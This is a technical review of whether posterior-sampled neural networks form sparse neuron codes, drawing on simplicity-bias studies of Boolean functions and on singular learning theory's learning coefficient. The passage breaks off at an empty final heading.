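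Under lazy scaling, random features have a log-probability penalty of about 730. The alternative is one aligned neuron per class. Making these two neurons' weights large enough gives a penalty of about 710. Each neuron must also stay inactive on the 250 inputs of the other class. Under the prior, its weighted sum is negative with probability 1/2 on each input, so this adds $250\ln 2$, or about 173, per neuron. The total is about 1,050, so random features are more probable. If the aligned neurons supply only part of the output, their total falls to about 880, which is still higher than 730.

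With the feature-learning prior, the penalty for random features is about 180 million, because the outgoing weights would have to be enormous compared with their prior. The penalty for two aligned neurons is about 354,000. The penalty for silence on the other class is still only 347 in total, so the posterior now favours alignment by a huge margin.

The lazy result depends on having enough neurons, because the same estimate favours aligned neurons once there are roughly two to three examples per neuron. *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks* (2025) finds that feature learning can still occur under lazy scaling. In networks with standard scaling whose width grows in proportion to the data, the hidden features change nontrivially even though the predictions match a Gaussian process with a rescaled prior. These changes don't show that such networks have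 a sparse or redundant code.

### Can a few outliers be reconciled with norm spreading?

The outliers seem to conflict with the Dirichlet result of Kobialka and colleagues, in which copies of a neuron share its output fairly evenly without increasing the norm. One neuron whose activity and outgoing weight both equal 22.4 gives the same output and the same sum of squares as 500 neurons for which both equal 1.

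Van Meegen and Sompolinsky's leading-order equations have the same tie, since they still hold if we split an outlier into such copies. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky assume a small number of outliers, and the equations then give the size of each one. The number three, rather than six or twelve, comes from the samples.

A possible explanation is that the Dirichlet distribution describes how the contribution to the output is divided among a given set of aligned neurons, but not how many neurons should be aligned. Aligning each additional neuron constrains its incoming weights, which may favour a small number of aligned neurons. The following estimate is unpublished and still needs to be checked.

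In the two-class example, an extra copy that produces a substantial share of an outlier's output must be inactive on the same 250 inputs as the outlier. This has a prior probability of $2^{-250}$, or about $10^{-75}$, whereas a bulk neuron can be active on those inputs. Any of the other neurons could be the copy, and the two can divide the output in many ways, but at width 500 this multiplies the probability by less than $10^5$. One outlier per class should therefore be about 70 orders of magnitude more probable than two.

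In the theory's formula for a single neuron, even a copy that supplies only about half a percent of the outlier's output lowers the probability by a factor of about $10^{39}$. If half of the neurons were copies, keeping them silent would lower the log-probability by up to about 43,000 in total. The weights would lower it by much more, 354,000, however the copies divided the output, so a redundant code would still be clearly less probable.

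In linear networks, by comparison, neurons never have to be silent, so by the same argument the norm should be free to spread across them. In sampled linear networks, all neurons do contribute to the task.

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky followed a noisy chain in a ReLU network of width 100. The code that first appeared was not yet sparse, but it then concentrated in three outliers. Gradient ascent without noise stayed less sparse. This also fits the idea that the density of the weights is the same for one neuron as for several copies and only the volume favours one, since gradient ascent doesn't respond to volume. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky suggest instead that the noiseless runs got stuck in local optima. Both explanations could be right.

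The argument is weakest when silencing a neuron on other classes puts little extra constraint on its weights. In the toy task, the inputs of different classes are orthogonal, so large weights along one class don't affect the response to another. But if the other class's inputs point in the opposite direction, the same large weights also silence the neuron on them. The extra possibilities from copying may then dominate, and the norm would spread across more neurons. The argument is also weaker when there are few inputs, because aligning a neuron then fixes few weights. Rügamer's groups of up to 14 copies came from networks with five inputs, so they don't contradict the three outliers on MNIST, where each neuron has 784 inputs.

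One could test this by varying the angle between the classes and counting the aligned neurons. Some chains should start with a single outlier per class and others with ten copies, because a chain might otherwise keep the number it started with.

### How many neurons align in other settings

Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, consider a similar trade-off. In their method, each neuron can keep its prior distribution, become more variable along a useful feature, or specialise in that feature. They look for the combination with the lowest total penalty, adding a term for each neuron's departure from the prior to a term for how poorly the network fits the target. They present the method as a heuristic for estimating how quantities grow with width and data.

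Their formula gives a simple estimate of how many neurons with bounded activity specialise in one direction of a $d$-dimensional input. Under lazy scaling and ignoring constants, aligning $M$ specialised neurons adds a penalty of $Md$, and fitting the target adds $N/M$. The total is lowest at $M = \sqrt{N/d}$, which is 10 neurons if $N = 10{,}000$ and $d = 100$. So even under lazy scaling, a few neurons may specialise if there are enough data. For ReLU neurons, the same formula depends only on the total squared size of the specialised neurons, so it doesn't determine how many there are. Smaller terms would have to determine that, and the approximation omits terms of that kind.

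Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, trained a two-layer ReLU network of width 512 to compute the product of the first four values in a list of 35, each ±1. They used gradient descent with weight decay and added noise, which in the long run samples from the posterior. Once there were enough examples for the network to learn the task, only 9 of the 512 neurons correlated strongly with the target. These neurons had much larger weights on the four relevant inputs than on the rest.

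Nine is close to what the function needs. Six ReLU neurons without biases can compute it exactly:

- Four neurons have outgoing weight −1 and incoming weights (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) on the relevant inputs.
- Two neurons compute $\sigma(x_1)$ and $\sigma(-x_1)$, with outgoing weights 5 and 1.

If the norm had spread evenly over the whole network, one would expect dozens of copies of each neuron. This is good evidence that sparse codes can also form when the inputs are not orthogonal.

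Göring and colleagues also show why many theories miss the effect. A standard mean-field theory replaces the other neurons' influence on each neuron with an average and draws all neurons independently from one distribution. It roughly predicted when learning would start, but the error it predicted then fell much too slowly. Letting the prior variance differ between inputs and adapt to the data largely fixed the predictions.

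Their explanation for the small number of neurons is that those that happen to start out better aligned grow faster during training and reduce the remaining error, which leaves the others with little to learn. If so, there may be nine partly because of the path of the run, and not only because of the posterior. The correlation between these nine neurons and the target also doesn't establish that the other 503 are irrelevant.

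The amount of data can also limit the number of aligned neurons. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) studies a teacher with $k$ hidden neurons whose outgoing weights fall off as a power law with exponent $\beta$. The student knows these outgoing weights and learns the teacher's features one after another as the number of examples $n$ crosses sharp thresholds. The number of learnable features grows like $(n/d)^{1/(2\beta)}$ until it reaches $k$. For $\beta = 0.3$, doubling the data roughly triples the number of learnable features. A sampled network may therefore have few aligned neurons only because there were too few examples to learn the rest, so a test for sparse coding has to check whether the number of aligned neurons stops growing as data are added.

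## Is a bias towards simple functions a bias towards sparse networks?

Networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, and posterior sampling preserves this bias among the functions that fit the data. This gives little reason to expect a sampled network to be sparse, because a network that uses all its weights can still compute a very simple function.

### How strongly random weights favour simple functions

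Most of the evidence comes from Boolean functions, which map $n$ input bits to 0 or 1. Such a function has $2^n$ possible inputs, so one can write it as a list of $2^n$ output bits. With $n=7$ the list has 128 bits, so there are $2^{128}$, or about $3\times10^{38}$, functions. $P(f)$ is the prior probability that a network with random weights computes $f$.

In 2018, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis reported that ReLU networks roughly obey the bound

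$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants and $K(f)$ is the size of the output list after Lempel-Ziv compression, which replaces repeated patterns with references to earlier ones. This is only an upper bound, so complex functions must be rare, but simple functions can be rare too.

A perceptron is a network with no hidden layer. In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved that if a perceptron has $n$ binary inputs and no bias term, the number of input strings it labels 1 is equally likely to be any number from 0 to $2^n-1$. With seven inputs, the function that always outputs 0 therefore has a probability of 1/128, while all the functions that label exactly 64 strings 1 have a combined probability of 1/128. The paper also proves that in the limit of infinite width, each additional ReLU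 layer strengthens the bias towards unbalanced labels. In 2021 the same group argued that gradient descent finds functions in roughly the proportions that posterior sampling would.

These studies couldn't show that the bias made networks generalise, because they had no way to weaken it. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues found a way. They drew $10^8$ networks with seven inputs, ten layers of width 40 and tanh activations, and varied the standard deviation $\sigma_w$ of the Gaussian weights from 1 to 8. Larger weights push a tanh network from an ordered regime into a chaotic one, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Similar inputs then often get unrelated labels, which makes the function more complex.

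Even at $\sigma_w=8$, the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. This bias is still too weak to make a sampled function likely to be simple, because the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows like $2^K$. If each has a probability of about $2^{-aK}$, their total probability is proportional to $2^{(1-a)K}$. At $a=1$, all levels of complexity are about equally likely, which is roughly what Mingard and colleagues found at $\sigma_w=1$. At $a=0.9$, functions of complexity 130 are together about 1,000 times as probable as those of complexity 30.

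They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. On simple targets, networks that started with $\sigma_w=8$ generalised much worse than those with $\sigma_w=1$. On very complex targets, both generalised badly. Fully connected tanh networks also generalised worse on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images as $\sigma_w$ increased.

In ReLU networks, $\sigma_w$ had hardly any effect on the bias towards simple functions. It can't have any effect in networks without bias terms, because rescaling all the weights leaves every label unchanged.

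### Simple functions from dense weights

The tanh experiment also shows that simplicity can vary independently of weight sparsity. Raising $\sigma_w$ from 1 to 8 makes the functions far more complex but only rescales the weight distribution, so the weights remain equally dense relative to their typical size.

The perceptron is an even clearer example. It outputs 0 on every input only if all $n$ weights are negative, which has probability $2^{-n}$. This condition fixes the signs of the weights but leaves the distribution of their sizes the same as in the prior. This constant function is as simple as a function can be, and no other function is more probable, but learning that a perceptron computes it gives no evidence that any weight is small.

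A comment under *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works out a similar case with two inputs and a bias. If all three parameters are uniform between −1 and 1, the function that always outputs 1 has a probability of 13/48, compared with 2/48 for OR and 1/48 for AND. Among the perceptrons that always output 1, a given input weight has a magnitude below 0.1 about 13% of the time, compared with 10% in the prior, so the weights are slightly smaller but far from sparse.

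In networks with hidden layers, simplicity can arise in different ways. Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, distinguishes two:

- In a wide, shallow network, the output is a sum of many random contributions. By the central limit theorem, the result is a well-behaved random function (a Gaussian process). This simplicity comes from averaging over many active neurons, so it needs the opposite of a sparse network.
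- In a deep, narrow network, repeated layers can drive every input towards the same value. For a ReLU network without biases, the chance that a whole layer outputs zero for a given input is $2^{-w}$ at width $w$, and all later layers then output zero too. With width 5 and 100 layers, this happens about 96% of the time.

In the deep case, once a layer outputs zero for every input, no hidden neuron is relevant, even though none of the weights is zero. The network is then both simple and sparse in neurons, but only because its output no longer depends on its input.

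Counting relevant neurons is also hard when the function is so simple. If 100 neurons push the output well above zero, one can remove any single neuron without changing a label. Removing one neuron at a time and checking only the labels would therefore identify no relevant neurons, even though the layer as a whole may be needed.

### Why simple functions might have more weight settings

In another LessWrong post, *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, Bushnaq argues that networks generalise because their architecture gives simple functions exponentially more weight settings than complex ones. He compares this with computer programs, where exponentially more bit strings correspond to simple programs than to complex ones.

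The comparison depends on some parameters being free to vary without changing the function. In the earlier bit-string example, these were the bits after the END marker. In a network, they could be the incoming weights of silent neurons, as in the narrow-teacher theorem. The freedom could also come from groups of active neurons that share a task, or from changes to many weights that cancel out, which singular learning theory measures with its learning coefficient. We therefore can't tell from a large volume of weight settings which kind of freedom produces it, and only silent neurons make a network sparse in its neurons.

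Berchenko proves a version of the argument for random logical formulas. He draws a binary tree with $m$ internal nodes, labels each of these AND or OR at random, and puts a random variable or its negation at each leaf. If the smallest tree for a function has $L$ internal nodes, a large random tree computes the function with probability at least

$$\tfrac14\,(8n)^{-L},$$

no matter how large $m$ is. By the same reasoning as in the narrow-teacher theorem, guess and check with $s$ random examples is then unlikely to return a function that agrees with the target on at most a fraction $q$ of all inputs, provided that $4(8n)^L q^s$ is small.

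For a million examples of 784-pixel black-and-white images, Berchenko puts the maximum permitted size of the smallest tree at around 350,000 gates, ignoring constants. With constants included, the bound allows about 79,000 gates for better-than-chance accuracy and about 12,000 for 90% accuracy.

The sampled tree always has $m$ internal nodes, however simple its function is. For example, if one branch of an OR node is "$x_1$ or not $x_1$", the node is always true, and the other branch can have thousands of nodes without changing the node's output.

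The main objection to Bushnaq's argument is that it doesn't hold for parameterised models in general. *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* points out that simple functions don't dominate the parameter space of polynomials. Each polynomial has exactly one list of coefficients, so no parameters are free to vary, just as when every valid program appears only once. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) found that in quantum neural networks, any such bias seemed to shrink further once the model could express every Boolean function. In the tanh experiment, the same architecture had a strong or a weak bias depending on the scale of its weights, so the architecture alone isn't enough.

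Another commenter on the same post objects to describing the measured simplicity as low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an output. The measures in these experiments detect only certain kinds of regularity. Mingard agreed in the comments that Kolmogorov complexity isn't the best measure here.

### Networks that are logical formulas

The closest known link between simple functions and economical weights comes from *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025), an Oxford thesis. The relevant chapter is based on *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025).

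The chapter studies formulas in disjunctive normal form, which are ORs of clauses. Each clause is an AND of literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation. For example, "exactly one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 1" becomes

$$(x_1 \wedge \neg x_2)\vee(\neg x_1 \wedge x_2),$$

which has two clauses and a length of four literals.

In Mingard's two-layer network, each hidden neuron represents one clause. An incoming weight of 1 means the input bit must be 1, −1 means it must be 0, and 0 means the clause doesn't depend on it. The bias is 1 minus the number of incoming weights equal to 1, so the ReLU outputs 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise. The first clause above has weights (1, −1) and bias 0, so its neuron computes $\sigma(x_1-x_2)$. The output neuron combines the clauses with OR, and an overall switch can negate the result. With this switch, $2^{n-1}$ hidden neurons are enough for any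 function.

Every nonzero first-layer weight is one literal and adds 1 to the squared norm. The length of a function's shortest formula therefore equals both the smallest squared norm and the smallest number of nonzero first-layer weights with which this network can compute the function.

To estimate the prior, Mingard drew $10^8$ networks with four inputs, eight hidden neurons and first-layer weights uniform over −1, 0 and 1. All but 631 of the 65,536 functions appeared at least once, and functions with shorter formulas tended to be more frequent. The missing functions included parity, which is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. Its shortest formula has eight clauses of four literals, so all 32 first-layer weights must be nonzero and the eight neurons must match these clauses in some order. The probability of drawing such a network is $8!\cdot3^{-32}$, or about $2\times10^{-11}$. Parity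 is therefore about 700,000 times less probable than the average function, although a very short program can compute it.

But formula length predicts prior probability much less well in a wider network. Mingard's later experiments use seven inputs and 128 hidden neurons, for which one can calculate some probabilities from his formulas:

| Function | Length of shortest formula | Prior probability |
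|---|---|---|
| Always 0 or always 1 | 0 | at least 0.94 for the two together |
| 0 on one particular input, otherwise 1 | 7 | about $2\times10^{-4}$ |
| Copy of the first input | 1 | at most about $10^{-61}$ |

The function that copies the first input has a formula with only one literal, yet it is far less probable than the average function, whose probability is $3\times10^{-39}$. This prior switches on every neuron with a nonzero incoming weight. To copy $x_1$, practically all 128 clauses must therefore contain $x_1$, and each does so with probability about 1/3. If each neuron's outgoing weight could instead be zero with probability 1/2, surplus neurons could be silenced and the function would be much more probable, with the limit on its probability rising to about $3\times10^{-23}$.

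The constant functions instead dominate because each input makes about seven of the 128 random clauses true, and one true clause is enough to fix the output. A typical network that computes a constant has about 597 nonzero weights out of 896 in its first layer, while the sparsest such network has none. A function's shortest formula shows how sparse a network computing it could be, but is a poor guide to how sparse a random one is.

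### The formulas in posterior samples

Mingard also sampled networks of this size after conditioning on data, using a Markov chain that changes one weight at a time. In these networks, the outgoing weights could be zero. The targets included $k$-parity, the parity of the first $k$ bits, and the training data contained 16 to 96 of the 128 inputs.

Without a penalty on the weights, the sampled networks eventually learned parities up to $k=4$ but never did better than chance for $k=6$ or $k=7$. Their weight norms stayed high and hardly depended on $k$, even though the shortest formula grows from one literal at $k=1$ to 448 at $k=7$. This is direct evidence against inferring that a network's weights are sparse because its function is simple.

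By a rough estimate, about 70% of the hidden neurons should be switched off for $k=1$ with 64 training examples, compared with half in the prior. That leaves about 40 active neurons for a function that needs only one. Because inactive neurons keep their random incoming weights, about 69% of all first-layer weights should be nonzero, slightly more than the 67% in the prior. So conditioning on the data produces some neuron sparsity but no weight sparsity. Mingard describes the unpenalised first-layer weights for 4-parity as sparse, with many zeros, but a third of them would be zero by chance.

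A bias towards simple functions can also be harmful. If the target is 4-parity and the training data are the first eight of the 16 inputs, the sparsest network that fits them computes the parity of the last three bits. It gets all eight remaining inputs wrong. Mingard uses this example to explain why accuracy on 7-parity fell as the training set grew.

With a penalty $\lambda$ for each nonzero weight, the samples changed markedly. They learned 1-parity perfectly from 64 examples, their norms dropped, and for 4-parity they reached the exact shortest formula, with eight clauses. Mingard explains this with the approximation

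$$P_\lambda(f\mid \text{data}) \propto e^{-\lambda K_{\mathrm{DNF}}(f)}\,P_0(f\mid\text{data}),$$

where $K_{\mathrm{DNF}}$ is the length of the shortest formula and $P_0$ is the posterior without the penalty.

The approximation holds only if the sparsest network for each function outweighs all the others that compute it combined. In a first layer with 896 weights, there can be more than 1,700 ways to add one nonzero weight, so $\lambda$ has to be above about 7. The thesis reports $\lambda=0.01$, which by itself would lower the share of nonzero weights in the prior only from 66.7% to 66.4%. The effective penalty was presumably much stronger, possibly because the code also multiplied $\lambda$ by the factor of 1,000 that it applied to the training error, which would make it 10. In any case, the samples became sparse because of an explicit penalty on nonzero weights, which a uniform prior doesn't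 have.

The exact match between clauses and neurons is also specific to this design. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) extracted the codes that ordinary trained networks use to compute such formulas, and found that the networks represent features by combinations of neurons. A short formula can therefore involve many neurons even in a network that has learned it well.

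### Which complexity measures follow the number of neurons

Even the smallest possible number of neurons doesn't closely follow most measures of simplicity. For functions of seven bits and an ordinary ReLU network with one hidden layer and biases, some examples are:

| Function | Inputs with output 1 | Literals in the shortest formula | Hidden neurons that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
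| All bits are 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Copy of the first bit | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority of the bits | 64 | 140 | 1 |
| Parity | 64 | 448 | 7 |
| Typical random function | about 64 | roughly 128 | at most 64 |

In this literature, **entropy** measures how evenly a function's outputs divide between 0 and 1. Low entropy limits the number of neurons a function needs, since a function with $t$ ones never needs more than $t$ clauses. We can infer very little about that number from high entropy, since the functions in the last four rows have almost the same entropy but need very different numbers of neurons.

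**Formula length** follows the number of nonzero weights in Mingard's network, but not in an ordinary one. A formula for majority needs 35 clauses of four literals, but one ReLU neuron can compute majority by adding up the bits and subtracting 3. No function needs a longer formula than parity, whose shortest formula is more than three times as long as a typical random function's. Seven ReLU neurons can compute parity as a zigzag function of the sum of the bits, high when the sum is odd and low when it is even.

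**Compressed size** depends on repetition in a function's list of outputs. Mingard compares two functions whose lists compress well because each repeats a short pattern, 0100 in the first and 01001 in the second. The first function is a clause with two literals, because a pattern of length four depends only on the last two input bits. A pattern of length five doesn't line up with the bits, and the shortest formula for the second function keeps growing with the number of inputs.

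**Program length** is the most general measure and the least informative about the number of neurons in a feedforward network. A short program can run a loop many times, while a feedforward network needs separate neurons for each step. This difference shrinks if the network can reuse its neurons. *Descriptive Complexity for Neural Networks via Boolean Networks* considers networks with arbitrary connections and unlimited running time, and shows that their size is polynomially related to that of equivalent sets of Boolean rules. This result concerns how compactly one can write a network down, and doesn't imply that a randomly drawn network will be close to the smallest one for its function.

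## What does singular learning theory say about unused neurons?

If a neuron is silent, its incoming weights can vary without changing the network's function. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory summarises this kind of freedom in one number, the learning coefficient $\lambda$. A set of well-fitting networks with a lower $\lambda$ tends to contain more of the posterior. Unused neurons can lower $\lambda$, but so can other kinds of redundancy.

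### Free energy and volume

The theory usually assumes noisy data, so its posterior reweights the prior by how well each weight setting fits. If $L_n(w)$ is the average loss on $n$ examples and $\varphi(w)$ is the prior density, the free energy is

$$F_n = -\log\int e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, use Watanabe's expansion of this quantity for large $n$:

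$$F_n = nL_n(w_0) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O(1).$$

Here $w_0$ is a best-fitting weight setting and the multiplicity $m$ is a whole number, usually small.

The two middle terms come from the volume of weight settings with near-minimal loss. Let $K(w)$ be a network's expected loss minus the lowest possible value. The volume of settings with $K(w)\le\varepsilon$ shrinks like $\varepsilon^\lambda(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{m-1}$ as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. With $n$ examples, the posterior is mostly on settings whose excess loss is of order $1/n$. Substituting $\varepsilon=1/n$ and taking the negative logarithm of the volume gives the two terms.

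In a regular model, where every parameter has its own distinct effect, each of the $d$ parameters must lie within about $1/\sqrt n$ of its best value. The volume is then of order $n^{-d/2}$, so $\lambda=d/2$. Neural networks usually have a smaller $\lambda$ because some changes to their weights have little or no effect.

The expansion also applies to separate regions of weight space, and each region's posterior probability is proportional to $e^{-F_n}$. If two regions fit equally well but have coefficients of 2 and 3, the first is about 1,000 times as probable at $n=1{,}000$, ignoring constants. *Patterning* (2026) describes this as a preference for simpler solutions, with simplicity measured by $\lambda$. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that the lowest local coefficient in a region determines the coefficient of the whole region.

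### One surplus neuron

The simplest example is a network with a single linear neuron, $y=w_1w_2x$ plus noise, when the true function is zero, so the neuron is unnecessary. If the inputs and the noise have variance 1, then $K=w_1^2w_2^2/2$, so most of the posterior lies where $|w_1w_2|$ is at most about $t=1/\sqrt n$.

If both weights are uniform between −1 and 1, a fraction $t(1+\ln(1/t))$ of the prior satisfies $|w_1w_2|\le t$. This gives $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$, while a regular model with two parameters has $\lambda=1$. At $n=10{,}000$, $t$ is 0.01 and the fraction is 5.6%. If both weights had to be within 0.01 of zero, the fraction would be 0.01%.

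A uniform draw from this region usually has one weight near zero and one that is much larger. At $n=10{,}000$, the median size is about 0.015 for the smaller weight and 0.25 for the larger, compared with 0.29 and 0.71 in the prior. The larger weight's median keeps falling as $n$ grows, roughly like $n^{-1/8}$, so the samples move slowly towards the point where both weights are zero.

This drift happens only when the neuron has one input. Suppose the surplus neuron computes $a\,(w\cdot x)$ with ten inputs, so that $K$ is proportional to $a^2\|w\|^2$. Under the prior, the single weight $a$ is much more likely to be small than all ten incoming weights are to be small together. The coefficient is still 1/2, but now $m=1$, and the incoming weights stay close to their prior. If the prior for $w$ is uniform in a ball of radius 1, the median length of $w$ falls only from 0.933 to 0.926. A typical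 sample has one weight near zero and ten of ordinary size, so the neuron contributes almost nothing to the output, but its weights are not sparse. The same calculation works for a ReLU neuron without a bias if the inputs are symmetric around zero.

### Silent neurons and cancelling neurons

If the best-fitting settings form a smooth surface and the loss rises quadratically in every direction away from it, $\lambda$ is half the number of constraints that define the surface. We can apply this to the earlier example with 10 inputs, a teacher of width 2 and a student of width 100, now with continuous weights and a smooth activation function such as tanh.

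Copying the teacher and silencing the other 98 neurons takes 120 constraints, so $\lambda=60$. A regular model with the same 1,100 weights would have $\lambda=550$. If two surplus neurons cancel each other instead of being silent, there are 129 constraints and $\lambda=64.5$. At $n=1{,}000$, this favours silence by a factor of $1000^{4.5}$, or about $3\times10^{13}$, which is far larger than the number of possible pairs. If the expansion is accurate at this $n$, it supports the earlier argument that silent neurons are the most common kind of surplus neuron once the data determine the function.

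A linear network of the same size has a much lower learning coefficient, even though none of its neurons are silent. Its weights only have to produce the right ten coefficients of the linear function, so there are ten constraints and $\lambda$ is half that number, 5. We therefore can't tell which of two networks has more unused neurons just by comparing their learning coefficients.

The learning coefficient can also be low because components that are in use back each other up. Suppose the output is wrong only if two components both fail, and the error is proportional to the product $uv$ of their errors. Then $K$ is proportional to $u^2v^2$ and $\lambda=1/2$, the same as if one of the components were unused.

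### Bounds for oversized ReLU networks

The ReLU has a kink, so the standard theory, which requires smooth functions, doesn't cover it. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, instead derived an upper bound directly. They assume that a smaller ReLU network generated the data, with Gaussian noise, and that the student has at least as many layers and is at least as wide in each. The expected free energy is then at most

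$$nS+\lambda_{\mathrm{ReLU}}\log n+C,$$

where $S$ is the unavoidable loss from the noise and $C$ does not depend on $n$. If the inputs are bounded or never negative, $\lambda_{\mathrm{ReLU}}$ is half the number of parameters in the smaller network, however large the student is.

A teacher with 10 inputs and width 2 has 25 parameters including biases, so the bound on the coefficient is 12.5. A student of width 100 has 1,201 parameters, and a regular model of that size would have a coefficient of 600.5. If the inputs are unbounded and can be negative, each of the student's 98 surplus neurons adds 1/2, which raises the bound to 61.5.

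The proof finds one region of weight space that is large enough:

- The student's copy of the teacher must be accurate to within about $1/\sqrt n$ in each weight.
- In later layers, the surplus neurons have negative incoming weights and biases. ReLU activities are never negative, so these neurons are always off and their weights can vary within fixed ranges.
- In the first hidden layer, a sufficiently negative bias does the same if the inputs are bounded. With unbounded inputs, the proof makes these neurons' outgoing weights small instead.
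- Surplus layers pass the signal on through positive weights, and later weights compensate for the changes.

Only the weights that must be accurate to $1/\sqrt n$ add to the coefficient, so surplus neurons that are switched off don't increase the leading term of the free energy. If the generalisation error has the usual expansion, its leading term is at most $\lambda_{\mathrm{ReLU}}/n$, a bound that doesn't grow with the size of the student network.

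As with the narrow-teacher theorem, this doesn't imply that a typical sample has many switched-off neurons, because other regions may contain more of the posterior. The constant $C$ also includes the penalty for switching neurons off, which grows with the student's width.

The prior probability that a neuron is off for every input can be very small. Suppose the ten inputs fill the cube from −1 to 1, and all weights and biases are uniform over the same range. A neuron is then off for every input only if its bias is negative and larger in absolute value than the sum of the absolute values of its ten incoming weights. This has probability $1/(2\cdot 11!)$, or about $1.3\times10^{-8}$. The probability that an outgoing weight is within $1/\sqrt n$ of zero is $1/\sqrt n$, which is larger for $n$ below about $6\times10^{15}$. With any realistic amount of data, a neuron under this prior is therefore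 more likely to be unused because its outgoing weights are small than because it is always off, and 61.5 is a more useful figure than 12.5. Neurons that are always off would be more likely if the prior allowed larger biases or the inputs filled only a small part of the cube.

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives a new upper bound on the local learning coefficient for smooth activation functions, because an earlier bound is sometimes far from the known values. The earlier bound applies where the set of optimal weights is smooth, so the paper looks at singular points, such as places where several pieces of that set meet. But singular points don't always have a lower coefficient. Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, studies points of networks with polynomial activations where one would expect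 the coefficient to drop, and finds that it stays at half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the architecture's symmetries.

### Six features in two neurons

To test the free energy formula against actual posterior samples, Chen and colleagues used a toy model of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has hidden neurons. The network compresses six inputs into two hidden values and then tries to reconstruct them:

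$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b).$$

Only one of the six inputs is nonzero at a time. Each feature corresponds to a column of $W$, which one can draw as an arrow in the plane. At many of the points where the gradient of the loss is zero, the arrows for the represented features form a regular polygon.

| Configuration | Features represented in the polygon | $\lambda$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 5 | 7 | 0.06874 |
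| 6-gon | 6 | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

The 6-gon has a higher coefficient because it fixes three more parameters, the two weights of the sixth column and its bias. The lower $\lambda$ of the 5-gon outweighs its higher loss when there are few examples, but as the number of examples grows, the loss term $nL$ dominates and the posterior moves to the 6-gon.

The formula predicts the switch at $n=601$, including a constant for the prior because the 6-gon has larger weights. Without that constant, the predicted switch would be at about $n=445$. Chen and colleagues drew posterior samples with a standard Gaussian prior for ten datasets at each sample size, and observed the switch between 600 and 700 examples. Their classification of the samples became unreliable below 400 examples.

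The unused sixth column of the 5-gon can have any length up to 0.53 if its bias is negative enough, while the other five columns have length 1.17. So even here, a lower learning coefficient means that weights are free to vary, and they need not be close to zero. The unused column also represents a feature rather than a hidden neuron. Rotating all the columns together changes neither the function nor the Gaussian prior, so the posterior doesn't favour giving each feature its own hidden neuron.

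Some other configurations do have dead neurons in the output layer. A large negative bias keeps such a neuron off for every input, which leaves more weights free to vary and lowers the coefficient. But these configurations have high loss, so they can dominate the posterior only when there are very few examples.

Chen and colleagues also trained the model with stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 examples, starting some runs near a 4-gon and 400 others at posterior samples for $n=100$. The loss tended to stay near the values of known configurations and then drop suddenly, while the estimated coefficient rose. Some runs went from a 4-gon to a 5-gon, but they never observed a step from the 5-gon to the 6-gon. They suggest that this step may be possible but very unlikely at any given moment in training. By their formula, the 6-gon is about 1,700 times as probable as the 5-gon at $n=1{,}000$.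 Training can therefore leave a feature unrepresented even when practically all posterior samples would represent it.

### Estimating the coefficient of a trained network

Nobody can calculate $\lambda$ exactly for a large trained network. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced a local version, $\lambda(w^*)$, which measures how the volume of good settings shrinks near one particular setting $w^*$. They also proposed an estimator that works for large networks:

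$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\left[\mathbb{E}\,L_n(w)-L_n(w^*)\right].$$

The average is over weights near $w^*$, drawn with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\right).$$

$\beta$ controls how strongly the loss matters, and $\gamma$ keeps the samples near $w^*$. To draw the samples, one starts at the trained weights and repeatedly takes a small gradient step on a batch of examples, with a pull back towards $w^*$ and some random noise (stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics). One then averages the loss over these steps, subtracts the loss at $w^*$ and multiplies by $n\beta$.

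The formula works because of the volume law. If the volume with excess loss up to $\varepsilon$ grows like $\varepsilon^\lambda$, the average excess loss of the samples is $\lambda/(n\beta)$, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives $\lambda$.

Estimates of the coefficient are not always reliable. Chen and colleagues obtained negative estimates at some highly singular points, although the true coefficient is always positive. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) report that the estimator can be accurate for deep linear networks, where the true values are known, but that its results depend on $\beta$ in ways they don't fully understand.

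Even an exact value of the local learning coefficient $\lambda$ would not measure how many weights are zero. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that smooth, invertible changes of coordinates leave this coefficient unchanged. For example, if we rewrite a model in terms of $v=w+1$ for every weight $w$, every zero becomes a one but $\lambda$ stays the same.

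### Does a lower coefficient make a network easier to compress?

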